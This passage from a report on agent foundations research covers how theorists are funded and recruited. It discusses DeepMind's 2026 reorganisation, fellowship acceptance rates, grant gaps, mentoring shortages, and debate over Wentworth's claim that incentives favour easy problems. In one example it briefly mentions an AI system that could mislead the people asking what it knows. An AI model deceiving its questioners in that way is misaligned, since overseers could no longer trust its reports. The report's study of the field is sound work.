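Theory that is useful to a company may also help build more powerful AI. Richens and colleagues describe how their result could make agents safer, but they also argue that it supports designing agents with explicit world models and could help people choose tasks for training general agents. That gives a company two reasons to pay for the work, safety and capability. The possibility that such theory could help build more powerful AI is close to the risk Nate Soares gave in 2018 as his main reason for keeping MIRI's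 research private.

Professors with permanent posts have more freedom than company researchers to spend years on one question, but this is much less true of other people at universities. Carey's institute closed, and students have to graduate. Everitt, by contrast, worked on causal models of incentives at one company for at least five years, longer than most projects by independent theorists have lasted. This is only one case, and companies may well have ended other projects without announcing it.

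### Google DeepMind in 2026

In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes to Google DeepMind's teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and led it since, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. The chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other prominent researchers left Google. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked and asked whether Hassabis would still have real influence over the company's direction.

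Google also decided to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team appears to be separate from the researchers, such as Everitt, who work on the safety of future, more general systems.

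One of those researchers, Josh Engels, left in 2026 and warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a first-hand account of another departure that year. The dispute was about the company's ethical promises, not whether staff could do theory, so neither case is much evidence about working conditions for theorists.

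The change of leadership could still affect them. A small theory group in a large company depends on a few managers who think the work is worth doing, much as MIRI's team depended on Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky until they lost hope in its work.

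## Who can do this research, and who is kept out?

Agent foundations has few formal entry requirements, and some programmes accept people without an advanced degree. In practice, a newcomer has to hear of the field, know a good deal of mathematics, get into a small programme (often in London or Berkeley), find a mentor, and live on short-term grants, possibly for years, before producing a first result. Most of the evidence about who overcomes these barriers comes from AI safety as a whole, where most research is experimental. The evidence on theorists consists of little more than entry rules and individual stories, and hardly anyone has tracked the people who dropped out.

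### Hearing of the field

In a comment on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), someone from MATS listed the main ways recent applicants had found the programme. Personal recommendations came first, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals course, the forum LessWrong, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and student groups. Most of these channels reach people who already follow AI safety or know someone who does.

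The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project attracted applicants from 466 institutions, which shows that many researchers will apply when a public body offers money. But we can't learn how many suitable mathematicians never hear of a programme by asking applicants how they heard of it.

### How much mathematics does a newcomer need?

Iliad selects people for its courses and fellowships by their estimated mathematical strength, and Vanessa Kosoy wants applicants who have proved original theorems. Dovetail (2026) asks for "mathematical maturity", meaning readiness for research at graduate level. Its leaders have met many undergraduates with this maturity, but all of them had studied well beyond their degree courses. Dovetail requires no other knowledge, because "no one is an expert in agent foundations".

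Knowledge matters more than credentials in agent foundations research. Iliad doesn't require a doctorate even for its Fellowship. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, and Nate Soares prepared for his first MIRI workshop by studying textbooks. People can therefore enter the field without a doctorate, but these examples don't show how often those who try succeed. Studying alone also costs more, because self-taught people don't get the stipend that many doctoral students receive.

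### Getting into a programme

Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026, more than three times the number of people working full-time in technical AI safety in September 2025. Only a small share of these fellows will be theorists.

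Selection is also unreliable. According to the review, even the best candidate assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and some programmes have to read thousands of applications. Suppose a fellowship's assessment scores and applicants' later performance both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. If the fellowship accepts the top 3 percent of applicants by score, it will admit only about a fifth of the 3 percent who would have performed best.

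Applying can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on the forms for particular mentors and three on a work test, and did not get an offer. Applicants whom MATS rejects early spend much less.

The acceptance rates of the programmes open to theorists differ widely:

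| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Rate | What applicants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | more than 800 proposals | 60 | about 7 percent | A research grant, usually through an employer |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 40 people | 16 | 40 percent | A month of teaching |
| Dovetail, autumn 2024 | 14 people | 3 | 21 percent | Paid part-time research under a mentor |

These rates are a poor measure of how hard each programme is to enter, because different people applied to each. Most lead applicants to the Alignment Project needed an employer, and many had already earned a doctorate and got an academic job. A self-taught applicant who would probably have got into Iliad's April course could hardly have led a project funded by the Alignment Project.

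The acceptance rate also depends on how many unsuitable people apply. If another 200 people had applied to Iliad's April course and none had met its standard, the course would have admitted the same 16 people, but its acceptance rate would have fallen from 40 percent to less than 7 percent.

A programme's acceptance rate depends on which applicants are counted. In summer 2025 MATS accepted about 4 percent of those who started an application but about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down the summer 2026 applicants by track, including theory, but applicants who chose more than one track, such as theory and experiments, are counted in each.

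People who treat a low average acceptance rate as their own chance of getting in may give up too early. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* warns highly promising candidates against this, since their chances can be much better than average. It estimates that applying to that fellowship takes most people two to four hours.

### Living in Britain or the United States

Iliad's autumn 2026 programmes take place in London and Berkeley. Iliad cannot sponsor visas, although it has written letters of invitation that may help at the border. It admits some strong candidates early and promises decisions within two weeks of the deadline. For the November course, a foreign student who is not admitted early could have only three weeks to arrange a visa before teaching begins.

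Dovetail's 2026 fellowship was remote but open only to people in Britain, because of its funding. Neither its 2024 fellowship nor Kosoy's 2022 job at ALTER limited applicants to one country, so the work rarely has to be done in a particular place, though meeting in person may help people learn. No programme seems to have published how many people it lost because of visas or residence rules.

### Money between grants

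A fellowship usually ends long before a theorist can expect a result. Members of Dovetail have taken from about three months to more than a year to finish a first paper, and Alex Altair worked for three years without a result. Dovetail tells applicants that big results in the subjects it studies seem to take longer than its ten-week fellowship.

Suppose a newcomer needs two years of funding. Iliad's Fellowship pays $18,000 over three months, and most of that may go on travel and housing in London. At $30,000 a year, the other 21 months would cost $52,500. Covering them with six-month grants would take four successful applications in a row. If each application had a 70 percent chance, only about 24 percent of people would be funded throughout, even if none of them did anything wrong. With a single two-year grant, 70 percent would be.

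The $30,000 figure comes from an argument about whether a physicist new to alignment should apply to MATS. One critic thought that fellows spend their energy applying for an extension and then for a grant, and that with $30,000 a year the physicist could start thinking about alignment from scratch. MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that people so new to research should not feel pushed to write competitive grant applications, and it wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding. MATS does give many fellows more time, and in one recent cohort three quarters went on to a six-month extension.

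Even experienced researchers can go without funding. Abram Demski had none a month after leaving MIRI, despite years of published work. Savings or a partner's salary make such a gap much easier to survive, but there are no figures on how many theorists rely on either.

### Finding a mentor

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 research leaders, hiring managers and funders in AI safety. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even when they had money to hire. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and the best evidence of this was a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

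This is a particular obstacle for mathematicians from outside the field. A professor who knows their work well may be unknown to the people hiring, so these mathematicians first need a mentor inside AI safety, and agent foundations has few. Altair found it hard to keep up with four newcomers. If each of the 10 to 15 full-time equivalents in the narrow field supervised two, there would be only 20 to 30 places.

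tsvibt, who had done this research for about ten years, wrote in the 2025 essay *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* that the most important problems in alignment are usually "illegible", or hard for others to understand and judge. According to the essay, people who work on these problems are less likely to find funding, jobs, mentors or collaborators. It offers no evidence for this, and tsvibt describes it as quickly written.

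### Do incentives favour easy problems?

Wentworth argued in 2024 that the field's incentives drive out people who work on hard problems. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, even though he lost them in the park. He mostly assumed that the field works this way and tried to explain why.

In Wentworth's example, two newcomers each have a few months of funding. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when it could mislead the people asking. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate between AI systems and produces some simple results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he continues. It is easier to see that Bob has produced something than to measure whether his work makes a disaster less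 likely.

An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders drop anyone who has nothing to show at each review. If 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second pass each time, 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones after two reviews. About 94 percent of those left are working on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind or acted in bad faith. Wentworth accepted that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

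Wentworth also described a psychological effect he called "flinching away". A researcher wonders how to train an AI system when its sensors may have been tampered with, sees no way to begin, and within seconds turns back to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that progress on the easier problem will still help a little. Arguing against that reason doesn't help, because she soon finds another.

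His remedy was to recruit people who can make progress on the hard problems. He thought they would need roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, though not necessarily the degree. He had tried to train people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wanted the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and saw the ILIAD conference as a small start.

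Some of the history of agent foundations fits this account. Altair's first fellows published no papers because they had no results, whereas Timaeus, which can run experiments, grew to four times the size of CORAL. But Timaeus may have grown because its work is more useful. Funders also supported MIRI's theorists for years despite doubts about their results, so the selection is less harsh than in the calculation.

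### Replies to Wentworth

MATS disputed Wentworth's account of who enters the field. He thought that university clubs linked to effective altruism had been the main source of recruits, and that most of the clubs' members were ordinary science undergraduates. MATS commented that only about 20 percent of fellows in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that around half of those it accepted were working professionals. These figures seriously weaken his explanation of how the field came to be this way, at least for MATS, but they don't show how many fellows were at the technical level he wanted.

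Other critics questioned Wentworth's view of which problems matter. One argued in a later review of the essay that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was sensible prioritisation, because a problem has to be solvable to be worth working on. Another thought Wentworth was far too confident that debate leads nowhere, since the known objections do not rule out a method that combines several imperfect ideas.

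Another commenter thought that persisting with a doomed approach had probably done as much damage as choosing easy problems. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and Paul Christiano listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A recruit who is very good at working on hard problems could therefore spend years on an irrelevant one.

The most direct criticism of agent foundations came from a commenter who called it "a castle in the clouds". The commenter argued that alignment research became grounded only when people began to experiment on real systems, and that they waited too long to do so. The commenter also complained that theorists sometimes assume unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. A defender replied that taking a model to infinity is standard throughout science, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying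 to do without the boundary. The defender is right about the boundary, since work on embedded agency addresses this problem.

People connected with ILIAD were divided over Wentworth's essay, even though he had praised their conference. Kosoy liked the essay, but Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel responded with a parody accusing Wentworth of dismissing research he had not followed closely.

Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists has less evidence behind it than his claim that newcomers tend to give up on hard problems. He relied mainly on his impression of physicists and of the people at ILIAD, a theory conference. Such a conference attracts people who have stayed with hard problems, so their confidence doesn't show that physicists in general give up less often. Nobody has compared physicists with other newcomers.

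Recruiting physicists is also no use if they can't then find a job or a mentor. A doctoral student in physics commented on the essay to ask how to find out whether they had anything to contribute. They were willing to work as somebody's assistant for little pay, but they knew only of MATS, where they feared ending up on an easy problem. Nobody offered them a job or a mentor, though one reader recommended the PIBBSS Fellowship, another suggested thinking about minds from scratch with other physicists, and a third thought MATS would still be a good way to learn.

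### Whom do research teams hire?

MATS interviewed 31 leading figures in AI safety in early 2024 and divided researchers into three types. Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers are competent researchers whose main strength is managing people and projects.

MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) reports that most teams wanted Iterators, and nearly all expected to need more Amplifiers as they grew. Few wanted Connectors, unless they were experienced and had a strong record. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Small organisations usually exist to pursue their founder's ideas, so they have little use for a second person with a different vision.

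Agent foundations researchers are in an even weaker position than most Connectors, who can usually design and run experiments. MATS wrote in a footnote that theorists had few opportunities if their work was not about present or likely future kinds of AI. Universities valued Connectors more than AI companies and small organisations did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators.

MATS responded by giving more weight to Iterators when it chose fellows, because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. This supports Wentworth's point about selection and suggests that selection begins before anyone receives a grant. MATS also recognised that judging Connectors by short-term output would harm their development. It wanted to offer them something more like a residency, with plenty of conversation with experienced researchers.

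The interviews are biased, since existing organisations mostly want people who will help with existing work. One reader compared interviewing them to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

In late 2025, most teams still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Teichman also thought that training people to set new research directions might do more good than adding people to existing ones. These are forecasts, and he had not formally checked how accurate the 2024 forecasts had been.

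Job advertisements provide little information about theorists. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours website. Research was a main skill in 43 percent of them, but none of the website's 12 labels covers theory, mathematics or philosophy. At leading AI companies, 49 percent of jobs called for information security and 37 percent for research. The data exclude jobs that employers fill privately, which may include many jobs at small theory groups.

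### Do a few donors and forums narrow the range of ideas?

There is fairly good evidence that funders favour familiar ideas. The funders MATS interviewed in 2024 thought there were plenty of talented independent researchers. They wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's funding calls, and fewer speculative new agendas. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so a preference many of them share can shape much of the field.

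Slow feedback may make this worse. A commenter on Wentworth's essay cited the economist Robin Hanson's point that people can get ahead in an organisation by supporting either choices that later prove right or choices that are popular now. Supporting popular choices works better when nobody finds out for a long time who was right. Theorists and their funders are in this position because nobody can yet test an alignment method on a system much more capable than people.

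Unusual work can still get funded in a field with few funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets one enthusiastic recommender support a group that the others think worthless. ARIA and the AI Security Institute have also brought in public money, along with reviewers from other disciplines. Relying on a few donors is most harmful when they share tastes and advisers.

The evidence about forums is mixed. Conjecture's Refine programme advertised mainly within existing networks and attracted applicants who were too similar. Yet Wentworth's attack on most of the field was widely read on LessWrong, where readers can vote for posts. One later reviewer disliked it and suspected that it got its votes by being provocative. Forums therefore don't keep out dissent, but a bold attack may do better there than a careful theory that few readers can follow.

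### Does a test of mathematics exclude useful people?

Much of the early work in agent foundations is philosophical. Dovetail calls many of its ideas "pre-mathematical" because researchers must first find a way to express them mathematically. tsvibt thinks researchers must also question what truth, goodness and concepts are, and that those who discuss only tidy mathematical or experimental questions are still studying what is easy to study rather than what is needed. A mathematical test could easily reject someone who asks excellent philosophical questions but cannot prove theorems.

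But the field also needs people who can turn such questions into precise statements. Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, for example, needed a new definition of fairness and proofs that depend on it. Mathematical ability is also easier to assess than philosophical judgement. MATS found wide agreement that the most reliable way to recognise a good Connector was for several experts to talk with them at length, usually over weeks. Iliad could not do that for hundreds of applicants.

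Philosophers have other ways into the field. Many know formal logic or probability and could pass a mathematical test. Principles of Intelligence recruits from a wide range of disciplines, and the Alignment Journal accepts precise conceptual arguments as well as theorems. No programme has published how many philosophers it rejects or what they do next, so how much the field loses by rejecting them is unknown. The loss may grow if AI systems do more of the proving, because choosing the right question would then be a larger part of the work.

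The tests probably also exclude people who would be more useful as managers, teachers or organisers. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, and can help several others do more. But research fellowships are the usual way into AI safety, and they mostly select for research skills. Anecdotally, many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.
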